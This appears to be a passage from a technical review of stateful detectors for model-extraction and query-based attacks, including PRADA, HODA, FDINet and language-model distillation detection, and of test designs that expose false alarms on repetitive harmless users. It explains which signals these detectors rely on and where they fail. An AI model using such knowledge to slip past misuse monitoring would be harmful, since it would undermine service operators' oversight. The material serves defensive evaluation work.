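Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a limit on what similarity alone can achieve. They first consider a simple detector that rounds each of an image's $d$ values to the nearest whole number, and flags a query if the rounded image matches an earlier one. Harmless images come from separate bell-shaped distributions centred on different whole-number points. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each value. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the bound on the detection rate $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ at a false-positive rate of $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ is

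$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le 1-\big(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)^d(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}).$$

This bound is valid but much weaker than it could be. The term raised to the power $d$ is the probability that the noise changes every rounded value, but changing one is enough to escape detection. With $\beta=0.5$, $d=3{,}072$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the bound on the detection rate is almost 100%. Using the probability that at least one rounded value changes lowers it to about 1%.

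The more general theorem covers detectors that turn an image $x$ into features $H(x)$ and flag a query whose features lie within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier query's. It assumes that distances between features roughly follow distances between images:

$$K_L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert H(x_1)-H(x_2)\rVert\le K_U\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless images, and let $\delta$ be the noise that the attacker adds to an earlier query. The proof has three steps:

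1. The detector can flag the attack query only if $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\tau/K_L$.
2. It always flags a pair of harmless images that are within $\tau/K_U$ of each other. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $MK_U/\tau$ of pairs are further apart than that, so $\alpha_{\text{fp}}\ge1-MK_U/\tau$.
3. Rearranging gives $\tau\le K_UM/(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$. Putting this into the first step gives

$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le P\left(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right).$$

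For images with many pixels, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is nearly always close to $\beta\sqrt d$, so the bound changes abruptly around that distance. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With equal constants $K_L$ and $K_U$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the theorem allows nearly perfect detection if the average distance between harmless images is 10% greater than $\beta\sqrt d$, and almost no detection if it is 10% smaller.

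Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off on Blacklight and PIHA, using a million random images from each of two large collections as harmless traffic. They added noise to 100 images to imitate attack queries and varied the matching threshold. Detecting more attacks always meant more false positives, and stronger noise made the trade-off worse. Stronger noise also gives the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to move in. The experiments didn't include video, so they don't show the trade-off for harmless inputs that are close together.

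The theorem is also a limited guide to real traffic. It requires $K_L$ to be greater than zero, so different images must always have different features. The network in Stateful Detection compresses 3,072 values into 256, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different images the same features. Blacklight and PIHA use hashes, which aren't continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them either.

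$M$ averages over all pairs of harmless images, so it may barely reflect clusters of similar images. If 1% of pairs are nearly identical camera frames and the rest are unrelated photographs, the near-copies lower $M$ by only about 1%. The theorem still allows almost perfect detection with few false positives, but a detector that compares each frame with every earlier query would flag nearly all the camera frames. The false-positive rate in the proof is also per pair, not per query. With 10,000 stored images and independent comparisons, keeping the rate at 1% per query requires a rate of about one in a million per pair.

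Suppose a detector flags a query if its distance to the nearest earlier query is below a threshold. If this distance has the same distribution for harmless queries as for attacks, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so a detector that catches 90% of attack queries will also flag 90% of harmless ones. Better features can help if they make the two distributions differ. Otherwise, the detector needs other information, such as the order of the queries or the shape of the group they form.

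## How do detectors of model copying and misuse treat repetitive users?

Model extraction means sending queries to a model and training a copy on its answers. Detectors usually judge all of a client's queries together and flag the client if they differ from those of a typical harmless user. Harmless clients who repeat themselves also differ from a typical user, so they can be flagged too. Researchers rarely measure how often this happens, because they usually simulate harmless clients with random draws from a dataset. In one of the few tests with realistic sequences of queries, the detector setting that caught every attack caused so many false alarms that the researchers left those sequences out of the average.

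### PRADA: are the distances normally distributed?

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, present a detector for image classifiers that processes each query from a client as follows:

1. Find the class that the classifier predicts for the image.
2. Record the distance to the nearest stored image of that class. Store the new image too, unless it is unusually close to an earlier one.
3. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
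4. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$ for the rest, and flag the client if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

$W$ is roughly the squared correlation between the sorted distances and the values expected from a normal distribution, so it is close to 1 for normally distributed data. Juuti and colleagues expect distances between harmless queries to be nearly normally distributed because distances between random points in a bounded space are. Attackers often create queries by moving earlier ones a fixed distance, which produces spikes in the distribution of distances.

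Harmless video produces many small distances and a few large ones at scene cuts. Suppose the model assigns every frame to the same class, a share $p$ of the distances are large, and the others are small and nearly equal. The large distances then lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is more than three if $p$ is below 10%. PRADA therefore discards them if scenes last more than ten frames, and the result depends on the small distances. If these are normally distributed, PRADA raises no alarm. If the picture is mostly still with occasional movement, they may be closer to an exponential distribution, for which $W$ is about 0.82. This is below every threshold in the paper's main results, which range from 0.87 to 0.96.

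Short bursts of similar inputs are worse. If an estate agent uploads five similar photographs of each room, one distance in five is large. PRADA keeps these large distances, so $W$ is about 0.5 and the agent triggers an alarm soon after the hundredth photograph.

### How Juuti and colleagues tested harmless clients

Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 harmless clients, who each sent 6,000 images drawn at random from one source. Half the clients queried a handwritten-digit classifier and half a road-sign classifier. The team also simulated a self-driving car, using 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each sequence taken while approaching a sign. They sent all the sequences to the road-sign classifier five times, shuffling the order of the sequences but not the pictures within them.

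They divided each client's queries into chunks of 50 and counted a false positive if a chunk contained at least one alarm. The road-sign results were:

| Threshold $\delta$ | False-positive rate per chunk | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.0% | 3 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.6% | 3 of 4 |
| 0.94 | 0.1%, without the sequences | 4 of 4 |

A higher threshold can only add alarms, so the false-positive rate fell from 0.6% to 0.1% because the last row excludes the sequences. If the average weights the four kinds of road-sign client equally, the sequences must have had a rate of about 2% or more at a threshold of 0.90. At a threshold of 0.94 they caused "a large number of false positives", and Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment.

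Cuts between signs make up only about one distance in 30, so the simple calculation above suggests PRADA would discard them. The false alarms probably also come from uneven distances within each sequence, because the picture changes faster as the car gets close.

A rate per chunk is also a poor guide to how many clients trigger an alarm. PRADA keeps a client's old distances, so a low $W$ tends to stay low and one client can account for many flagged chunks. PRADA raised no false alarms for the digit classifier at the chosen thresholds, but with 15 clients this is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 18% per client.

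Later tests of PRADA on harmless images disagree widely, even when the images don't form sequences. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) reports a false-positive rate of 0.05% for users who sent 500 CIFAR-10 images each, with a threshold of 0.973. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 36% in most of its comparisons, with the same dataset, the same number of queries and a threshold of 0.97. The slightly lower threshold should have caused fewer false alarms, so the difference must come from the implementation, the classifier or how each team assembled its harmless clients.

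### HODA: are the images as difficult as usual?

HODA measures how difficult a user's images are for the classifier. The developer saves several copies of the classifier during training and numbers them from zero. An image's difficulty is the number of the first copy after which its predicted label no longer changes, so with five copies, difficulty ranges from 0 to 4. Attackers who lack images like the training data tend to send difficult images.

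For each user, HODA makes a histogram $H_u$ of these difficulties and compares it with the average histogram $H_n$ for normal images. The Pearson distance between them is

$$PD=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_n,H_u)}{\sigma_n\sigma_u},$$

where $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the bars in each histogram. To set the threshold, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 random sequences of normal images and took the largest distance among them. On CIFAR-10, with five copies, this gave 0.044 for users with 100 queries and 0.017 for users with 200.

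Suppose 50%, 20%, 12%, 10% and 8% of normal images have difficulties 0 to 4, while a user who photographs only one easy class has 85%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Subtracting the average of 20 from each number gives (30, 0, −8, −10, −12) and (65, −12, −16, −18, −19). The products of matching entries add up to 2,486, and the squares add up to 1,208 and 5,310, so

$$PD=1-\frac{2486}{\sqrt{1208\times5310}}\approx0.018.$$

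The table gives the distance for this user and some others:

| Images sent | Shares with difficulty 0 to 4 (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One easy class | 85, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.018 |
| Somewhat harder photographs | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 0.145 |
| Near-copies of an image with difficulty 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.035 |
| Near-copies of an image with difficulty 1 | 0, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 |

With the CIFAR-10 thresholds, the user with the easy class passes after 100 queries but would trigger an alarm if tested after 200. HODA tolerates easy images better than hard ones because easy images dominate the normal histogram. If each user sends near-copies of one randomly chosen image, and all the copies have the same difficulty, HODA flags half of these users after 100 queries and all of them after 200.

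A longer history makes the problem worse for the same reason as the longer windows discussed earlier. The threshold falls as if the images were independent, but a user's preference for one subject doesn't average out over more images.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 harmless users by drawing 100 images for each from the same 6,000 test images. HODA wrongly flagged one or two of these users (0.01% to 0.02%). They also simulated 10,000 users with images from STL10, another collection of photographs, limited to classes the classifier knows. HODA flagged 5.27% of these users. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would have removed almost all of these false alarms with little effect on detection, but a developer would know to do this only after testing such users.

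The STL10 test covers users whose images all come from the same unfamiliar source. The images are still random draws from that source, so the paper gives no false-positive rate for users who send video or near-copies.

### Votes over a batch

FDINet labels each query as suspicious or not by comparing the classifier's internal features for that query with those for typical training images. It then flags the client if the share of suspicious queries in a batch exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found false-positive rates of 1.7% to 4.1% for batches of 50 and zero for batches of 500.

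Independence between queries is enough to explain this improvement. On average, FDINet classified up to about 35% of harmless CIFAR-10 queries as suspicious, and it flagged a batch of 50 if more than 47% of its queries were suspicious. If queries are independent, about 3% of harmless batches of 50 exceed that threshold by chance, and practically no batches of 500 do. But if a client sends 500 near-copies of one image, they probably all get the same classification. FDINet would then flag about 35% of such clients, and larger batches wouldn't lower that rate.

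### Malware detection with one history for all users

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) protects a malware classifier against attackers who keep altering a malicious program until it passes as harmless. Like Blacklight, it compares each query with a history shared by all users. MalProtect's history holds up to 10,000 queries. It calculates six scores, and a trained model combines them into a verdict.

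One score divides the distance to the nearest earlier query by the average distance between programs in the training data, then subtracts the result from 1. An exact copy of an earlier query gets the maximum score of 1, so if two customers scan the same popular app, the second scan looks like an attack by this measure. That scan may not cause an alarm, because the most influential score measures how unusual a program is compared with the training data.

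Rashid and Such report a low false-positive rate per query for MalProtect, but their test doesn't show how it treats repetitive users. They selected unique programs without repetition, and at least 10% of queries in every test stream were attacks. A false alarm also has an unusual consequence, because MalProtect responds to a suspected attack by labelling the program as malware. A developer whose new release differs little from the previous one could therefore have it labelled as malware.

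### Templates and agents in language-model traffic

Customers of language-model services often send the same template with different data, run a fixed test suite every night, or retry a request after an error. Agents, programs that use a model for multi-step tasks, often resend the whole conversation at each step, so fifty requests from an agent may be fifty versions of one growing text.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test windows of 1,500 prompts. They turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the window with earlier harmless prompts using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two samples. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of MMD values between random samples of harmless prompts.

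The detector's false-positive rate was 0.3%, or about six of 2,100 harmless windows, far below the nominal 5%. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while the detector averages each window's score over 20 reference samples, which reduces random variation. Six other methods, including a version of PRADA adapted to text, had false-positive rates of 7.3% to 16.8%.

Liu and colleagues say that their harmless windows represent normal users, but each window is a random mixture of prompts from a dataset. A real customer's traffic is usually much more uniform. Suppose 20 customers send equal numbers of prompts, each with its own template, and the similarity of two prompts is 1 if they share a template and 0 otherwise. For random windows of 1,500 prompts, the 95% threshold for the squared MMD is then about 0.0007. Other harmless windows have much higher average values:

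| Window of 1,500 harmless prompts | Average squared MMD |
|---|---|
| Random draws from all customers | 0 |
| One customer doubles its share to 10% | 0.0026 |
| 30 agent sessions of 50 requests each | 0.031 |
| A single customer | 0.95 |

The detector would flag every customer if it examined accounts separately, even though the reference data consists of those customers' own prompts. Examining all traffic together helps, but one customer running a large test suite could still cause an alarm. Agent sessions could also cause an alarm, even when every customer is equally likely to start a session, because 30 sessions cannot represent 20 customers evenly.

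The operator could calibrate on real sessions instead of random prompts. In this example, the threshold would have to rise to about 0.05 to keep the false-positive rate at 5% for agent traffic. The detector would then usually miss an attack that made up 10% of a window. Liu and colleagues' detector caught 93.7% of such attacks when the harmless prompts were drawn at random.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a defence that builds up a suspicion score over a session. When the score exceeds 0.6, the service adds references to obscure or obsolete knowledge to its answers, so that an attacker wastes queries following them up. At that threshold, the defence flagged none of 8,242 questions from medical, financial and legal benchmarks, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 1.3%.

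Benchmarks consist of separate questions on many topics, so they are a weak test of a score that accumulates over a session. The paper therefore also examined heavy users who send sustained, definitional or long technical queries. It describes their false-alarm rate as near zero, but the 95th percentile of their scores reached 0.57. That is close to the threshold, so users who are slightly more repetitive might trigger false alarms.

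### What Anthropic has published

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes detection in a real service. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which developers also do legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, so the public account of these campaigns came from Anthropic.

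Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: a very large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. Legitimate customers can show all three. For example, a company that tests its coding agent every night sends many similar coding prompts, and coding is one of the abilities that companies accused of distillation allegedly wanted to copy.

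Volume per account isn't a reliable sign either. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and a harmless customer who runs a suite of 500 prompts every night exceeds that in two days. Anthropic therefore also looks for coordination between accounts, such as identical patterns, synchronized timing and shared payment methods. Coordination is stronger evidence, but a company whose departments run the same software on separate accounts could look similar.

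Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms to attribute the campaigns to specific companies. Harmless repetition is much less likely to produce misleading evidence of this kind. But the attributions don't show how many innocent accounts the initial detection flagged. Anthropic says it has built several classifiers to detect distillation, but the post gives no false-positive rate by request, conversation or account, and no separate rate for harmless customers who use templates, test suites or agents.

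The share of harmless accounts that a detector blocks could be very different from the share of harmless requests it blocks. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless accounts are repetitive, and each sends 100 times as many requests as each of the others. If a detector blocks half of the repetitive accounts and no other harmless accounts, it blocks 1% of harmless accounts but about a third of harmless requests. A test that left out repetitive accounts would give a false-positive rate of zero for both accounts and requests.

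## Which test designs expose the failure?

The most informative test runs a detector on the same harmless data in three forms: one input from each source, all inputs shuffled, and all inputs in their original order. If false alarms increase once sources repeat, the cause is structural dependence. If they increase again in the original order, the cause is temporal dependence. Developers need other tests for new sources, later periods and kinds of repetition that are missing from the data. They also need to check that the detector still catches attacks, because a detector that never raises an alarm would pass every test on harmless data.

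### Three streams from the same data

Suppose a developer has ten frames from each of 1,000 cameras. All frames from one camera look alike, and a tenth of the cameras show odd but harmless scenes. The developer builds three streams:

- one random frame from each camera, in random order
- all 10,000 frames, in random order
- all 10,000 frames in the order the service received them, which here means one camera after another

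The table shows the average false-positive rate per frame for four simple detectors.

| Detector flags a frame if | One per camera | Shuffled | In order |
|---|---|---|---|
| it looks odd | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| it and the previous two look odd | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| it resembles any earlier frame | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| it resembles one of the latest 50 frames | 0% | 4.4% | 90% |

The one-per-camera and shuffled streams are both in random order, but cameras repeat only in the shuffled one. A gap in results between them therefore points to structural dependence. The shuffled and ordered streams contain the same frames, so a gap between those two can only come from temporal dependence.

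The last detector shows that the division between the two gaps depends on how much data the developer shuffles together. Among 10,000 shuffled frames, few have a near-copy in the previous 50 frames. If the developer shuffled only 1,000 frames from 100 cameras, near-copies would be closer together, and the rate would be about 36% instead of 4.4%. The rate for the ordered stream would still be 90%.

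The one-per-camera stream is also ten times shorter than the others. This affects detectors that search a growing history, because a longer history produces more chance matches. To remove this difference, the developer can split each longer stream into ten runs of 100 cameras and clear the history between runs, so that every run has 1,000 frames.

The ordered stream must follow the order in which frames actually arrive. If the 1,000 cameras took turns sending frames, the previous frame from the same camera would be 1,000 positions back, and the detector that stores 50 frames would raise no false alarms. A developer who instead joined the recordings end to end would measure a false alarm rate of 90%.

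The developer should also choose the test frames before shuffling. Otherwise the streams may contain different data, which reversed the ranking of two detectors in Youssef's experiment. A single shuffle can be unrepresentative, so the developer should average over several. To put error bars on the gaps, they can record each camera's false alarms in all three streams and resample whole cameras.

### What shuffling can't show about a stateless detector

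A stateless detector gives a frame the same verdict wherever it appears, so shuffling the stream can't change its measured rates. Matching rates in the shuffled and ordered streams are therefore no evidence that the threshold is right or that the rates will be the same on new cameras. They also don't show how the false alarms cluster, which requires counting alarm episodes in the original order.

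If some cameras send more frames than others, a stateless detector's flag rate can differ between the one-per-camera stream and the full stream. Suppose the detector flags every frame from one of 100 cameras and no others, and that camera sends 10% of all frames. The flag rate is 1% with one frame per camera and 10% with all frames. Weighting each camera by its share of the traffic removes this difference.

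A stateless detector is still useful for checking the three-stream test itself. If its rate differs between the shuffled and ordered streams, the developer has probably dropped some frames or used software that scores each input relative to its batch.

### New sources and later dates

All three streams can lead to an underestimate of the false-positive rate if the threshold was set on data from the same cameras. In the earlier example with ten calibration scenes, the measured rate was 0% on those scenes and 9.1% on new ones. Testing on sources kept out of both training and calibration fixes this.

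Splitting the data by source only works if the sources on the two sides are unrelated. For example, two accounts may belong to one company and use the same template. The developer can search for near-copies across the split and move linked sources to the same side. They should not delete near-copies within the test set, because those are the harmless repetition the test is supposed to include.

New sources from the same week can still share the weather, a news story or a software version with the calibration data. Testing on a later period addresses this. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the choice of split changes the results of two Android malware classifiers, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the apps randomly into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.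 The table compares its results with those from training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years.

| Split | F1, first classifier | F1, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training data. In practice, new families appear after training. Pendlebury and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to these similarities combined with changes in malware over time, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. F1 combines missed malware with false alarms, so the drop doesn't measure how much the false-positive rate rose.

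A developer can separate the effects of new sources and time with four test sets: old sources in the calibration period, new sources in the same period, old sources later, and new sources later. Youssef describes a 2026 study by Biswas that separates similar effects in network traffic by comparing a random split, a purely chronological split and a chronological split stratified by class. Biswas concludes that performance collapsed on the purely chronological split because the training data lacked some attack families, not because known classes had changed. For harmless traffic, the equivalent question is whether false alarms come from new customers or from changes in the behaviour of existing ones.

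One split date is not enough to compare detectors, because the better scorer can change with the date. Youssef compared two detectors at seven split dates, with between 60% and 90% of the records before the split. One detector scored higher at three dates and the other at four. *STRAL* (2026), which studies software that screens security alerts, divides the test period into ten consecutive segments and finds that the burden of false positives varies between them. The extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

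Flawed splits and unrepresentative data are common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from four leading conferences. In 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model at least partly used information that wouldn't be available in practice, for instance because the researchers ignored the order of events. These figures cover many kinds of mistake, so they don't show how many papers overlooked correlation among harmless inputs. Arp and colleagues also chose the papers as representative examples, not at random.

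### Stress sets of harmless repetition

A stress set contains one kind of harmless repetition, often in a larger amount than ordinary traffic does. Each kind tests something different:

| Stress set | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one image with random noise | Similarity without any trend over time | Changing light or movement |
| Bursts of photographs of one object | Short groups with small changes in angle | Problems that build up over a long stream |
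| Consecutive video frames, in order | Similarity together with trends | Users who repeat themselves days apart |
| Prompts from one template | Long stretches of identical text | Agents that resend a growing conversation |
| Exact copies | Retries and files that several users share | Copies that differ because of compression |

One stress set isn't enough. For example, Lee and colleagues' noisy copies barely test the phase of their detector that looks for trends in confidence. Consecutive frames test that phase well if the light fades or an object approaches.

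The number of independent sources matters most in any test on correlated data, so 300 sequences from 300 cameras are much better evidence than 300 sequences from three cameras.

Harmless sequences and attacks should also start from the same kinds of image. Otherwise a detector may learn to distinguish the sources instead of the behaviour. Arp and colleagues showed this with Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, the DREBIN classifier caught 96% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, it caught 85%. A link to Google's store was one of the classifier's five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

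Lee and colleagues started their attacks from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, while their harmless stills came from cameras. A developer could make such a test harder by also starting attacks from camera frames and taking bursts of photographs that resemble the attackers' starting images.

Stress sets show whether a failure exists, but not how often it will happen in operation. To estimate that, the developer needs to know how common each kind of repetition is in the service's traffic.

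### Varying the amount of correlation

A dose-response test varies the strength of the correlation and measures how the false-positive rate changes. With video, the simplest way to weaken the correlation is to keep fewer frames per second from the same recordings.

For example, suppose a detector averages the latest 20 scores and raises an alarm if the average is three standard deviations too high, calculated as if the scores were independent. Harmless scores are normally distributed, and the correlation between two scores $d$ seconds apart is $e^{-d/5}$. The false-positive rate per window is then as follows:

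| Frame rate | Correlation between neighbouring scores | False-positive rate per window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 0.98 | 24% |
| 1 per second | 0.82 | 14% |
| 1 every 5 seconds | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 1 every 25 seconds | 0.007 | 0.14% |

This curve is evidence that correlation is the cause, and it shows which frame rates are safe. If the rate had stayed at 24% throughout, the developer would have looked for another explanation, such as unusual image quality. A test at one frame every 25 seconds would have missed the problem.

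Changing the frame rate also changes how much time a window covers. Twenty frames cover two seconds at the highest rate and about eight minutes at the lowest, so the longer window can include real changes in the scene. Running the shuffled stream at each frame rate helps separate this effect from the effect of correlation, because shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring frames but keeps the same images.

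Reducing the frame rate helps much less with detectors that search their whole history. Suppose a scene lasts 100 seconds and all its frames match. A detector that flags every frame that matches an earlier one will flag 99.9% of frames at ten per second, 90% at one every ten seconds, and 50% at one every 50 seconds. A developer who tested only the two higher rates might wrongly conclude that the frame rate makes no difference.

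Developers can vary other properties in the same way, such as the number of near-copies per user, the share of a prompt that comes from a template, or the time between changes of source. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) considers changes of source in a detector that looks for new methods of making a language model give harmful answers. The detector should not raise an alarm when an attacker switches between two known methods, but its verdict depends on the latest 12 prompts, so it can raise one while those 12 include prompts from both methods.

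The latest 12 prompts always contain a mixture of sources if the source changes every five prompts, but only 28% of the time if it changes every 40. A test with rare changes could therefore miss most of the unwanted alarms. Qian and colleagues' streams consist of attack prompts, so their results don't give a false-positive rate for harmless users. A developer could, however, apply the same design to customers who alternate between templates.

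### Replaying real logs

Replaying a service's logs through the detector tests the actual mixture of users, repetition and timing, including kinds of repetition that a stress set missed. But it only works if the logs are complete. Suppose harmless images come in groups of ten near-copies, and a detector flags all but the first in each group. The false-positive rate is 90% on the full log. If the developer keeps a random 10% of the images to save time, many remaining images have no near-copy left, and the rate falls to 35%. Keeping all the queries from a random sample of users is safer. If the detector shares one history across all users, the developer should replay the complete traffic and sample users only when calculating the results.

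Published datasets often come from this kind of sampling. Youssef's version of CICIDS2017 contains 77% of the eligible records, and Youssef warns that the missing ones can break up runs of attacks. *STRAL* uses a 10% sample of one dataset, balanced by day, hour and label. Such a sample preserves how many events happen at each time of day, but not necessarily which events follow each other. *STRAL* also reconstructs the complete dataset and repeats the fitting and calibration on it.

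A log may also be too short. Two of the network recordings that Youssef studied contain 500,000 records each, but one lasts about four minutes and the other less than two. Neither is long enough to show how a detector with a one-hour window behaves.

Real logs rarely have reliable labels, so some of the "false alarms" may be undiscovered attacks. Removing every suspicious user before the test would be worse than keeping them, because highly repetitive harmless users are the most likely to look suspicious and be removed. Arp and colleagues advise against removing examples with uncertain labels from test data. The developer can instead have people investigate the flagged users, and can report the uncertain cases separately.

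A replay also can't show how users would react to the detector. If the service refuses a harmless image, the user may send it again several times, which adds repetition that wasn't in the log. A small trial in which the detector blocks live queries would reveal this.

### Comparing detectors at equal detection

A detector can eliminate false alarms by flagging fewer inputs, but it may then miss attacks. Blacklight's tuned settings removed all false alarms but missed about half of the attacks. To compare detectors fairly, the developer should adjust each one to catch the same share of attacks, such as 90%, and then compare their false-alarm rates. They should set the thresholds on one set of attacks and compare the detectors on another.

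Another test design fixes the false-alarm rate and compares detection. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, do this for detectors that monitor a classifier for changes in its errors. With a nominal threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run with no change was between 8% and 68%, depending on the settings. Each run contained several hundred to two thousand correlated checks.

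Prati and de Faria raised each threshold until only 5% of 200 simulated runs without a change gave a false alarm, then tested the detectors on 200 other runs. For one detector, the nominal threshold was 11.83, but the required threshold was 12.0 for runs of 1,000 inputs and 20.8 for runs of 3,000. A threshold that is right for a short test can therefore be much too low in longer operation.

At equal false alarm rates, this detector flagged a sudden 20-point drop in the classifier's accuracy on negative examples in 86% of runs, while another flagged it in 44%. A third detector, run at its default settings, flagged the drop in 96% of runs. But it also raised false alarms in 21% of runs without a change, so it may not be better than the first.

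Comparisons also need separate results for each type of harmless traffic. Operators can then weight the results by their own traffic and notice if a small group of customers can't use the service. Qian and colleagues address a similar problem by setting separate limits on the alarm rate for streams from one known source and for streams that switch between known sources. They then choose the lowest threshold that meets both limits.

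Pooled results can also misrepresent how well a detector catches attacks. Youssef tested one detector on three network recordings, each with a different type of attack. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.39, 0.96 and 0.85 on the separate recordings, but 0.94 when Youssef pooled them. An operator who faced mainly the first type of attack would get much worse results than the pooled 0.94.

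### Including a detector that can't work

A simple way to check an evaluation is to include a detector that ignores its inputs. If that detector scores well, the evaluation is not measuring detection. Žliobaitė (2013) used this idea in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* to examine a popular dataset of Australian electricity prices. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall, using 45,312 half-hourly records.

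Researchers used the dataset to test classifiers that detect changes in the data and then retrain. They took higher accuracy as evidence that the change detection worked. But price rises and falls come in long runs, so repeating the last label gives 85% accuracy, compared with 51% if the labels were independent.

Žliobaitė then tested a change detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the classifier discarded its past data and started learning again from the most recent labels. Without alarms, it always predicted a fall and was right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every record, it repeated the last label and was right 85% of the time. Between these two extremes, accuracy rose with the number of alarms, even though the alarms were unrelated to real changes. Of 17 published results that Žliobaitė collected, 11 were less accurate than repeating the last label.

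*The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that improved classifier accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a detector has found a real change. When testing an anomaly detector, the developer can add a dummy detector that raises the same number of alarms at random times or fixed intervals. If the dummy catches nearly as many attacks as the real detector, the attacks in the test are too long or the scoring rule is too generous.

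### A full protocol for an image service

Suppose a company runs an image-classification service and wants to suspend customers automatically when a detector reports an attack. About 80% of its customers send separate photographs, 15% send bursts of similar photographs, and 5% send frames from fixed cameras. The company is considering a similarity detector and a two-phase detector that also checks for trends in the classifier's confidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

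1. Before testing, the company decides what it will accept. It may wrongly suspend at most 2% of harmless customers in four weeks, and at most 5% of any one type. The unit is the customer, including all of its accounts, because one template or camera system can affect them all.
2. The developers save eight weeks of complete logs, with every query in its original order. They select 2,000 customers, including more camera customers than a random sample would contain, and people check for real attacks.
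3. They randomly assign 1,000 customers to development and 1,000 to the final test, keeping linked companies together. Development uses the first four weeks and the final test uses the last four.
4. They create 200 attacks for development and 200 for the final test, starting from the customers' own images. One attack method appears only in the final test. The attack queries arrive among a customer's ordinary queries.
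5. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the development attacks.
6. They run the three streams, the stress sets and several frame rates on development customers to find out what causes false alarms. They also add a dummy that raises alarms at random.
7. They fix all settings and replay the full traffic of the last four weeks once, in order, counting only the test customers. A separate replay includes the attacks.

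Each harmless customer counts once, as flagged or not flagged, so the developers can calculate exact 95% confidence intervals for each type. To get an interval for the number of alarms per customer, they would resample whole customers. The table shows the final results.

| Group | Similarity detector | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 182 of 200 (86% to 95%) | 181 of 200 (86% to 94%) |
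| Flagged customers with separate photographs | 3 of 600 (0.1% to 1.5%) | 1 of 600 (0.0% to 0.9%) |
| Flagged customers with photo bursts | 60 of 300 (16% to 25%) | 3 of 300 (0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Flagged customers with fixed cameras | 98 of 100 (93% to 99.8%) | 9 of 100 (4% to 16%) |
| All customers, weighted by type | 8.3% (7.5% to 9.1%) | 0.7% (0.3% to 1.2%) |

The two detectors catch almost the same share of attacks, so we can fairly compare their false alarms. The similarity detector exceeds both of the company's limits. With less sensitive settings, it flagged no harmless customers but caught only 104 of the 200 attacks, so those settings don't qualify.

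The two-phase detector meets the overall limit of 2%, even at the top of its confidence interval. It also meets the 5% limit for customers with separate photographs and photo bursts, but not for customers with cameras. The company can therefore allow automatic suspension for the first two groups and have a person review every alarm on a camera customer. The confidence intervals don't account for differences between these four weeks and other periods, so the company should keep measuring each customer group after launch.

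In the development tests on camera footage, the detector flagged 0.1% of queries in the shuffled stream and 2% in the original order. The additional alarms disappeared when cameras sent less than one frame a minute. Gradual changes in light are a likely cause. To reduce these alarms, the developers could change the second phase or make it ignore slow trends, but they would have to recheck that the detector catches 90% of attacks.

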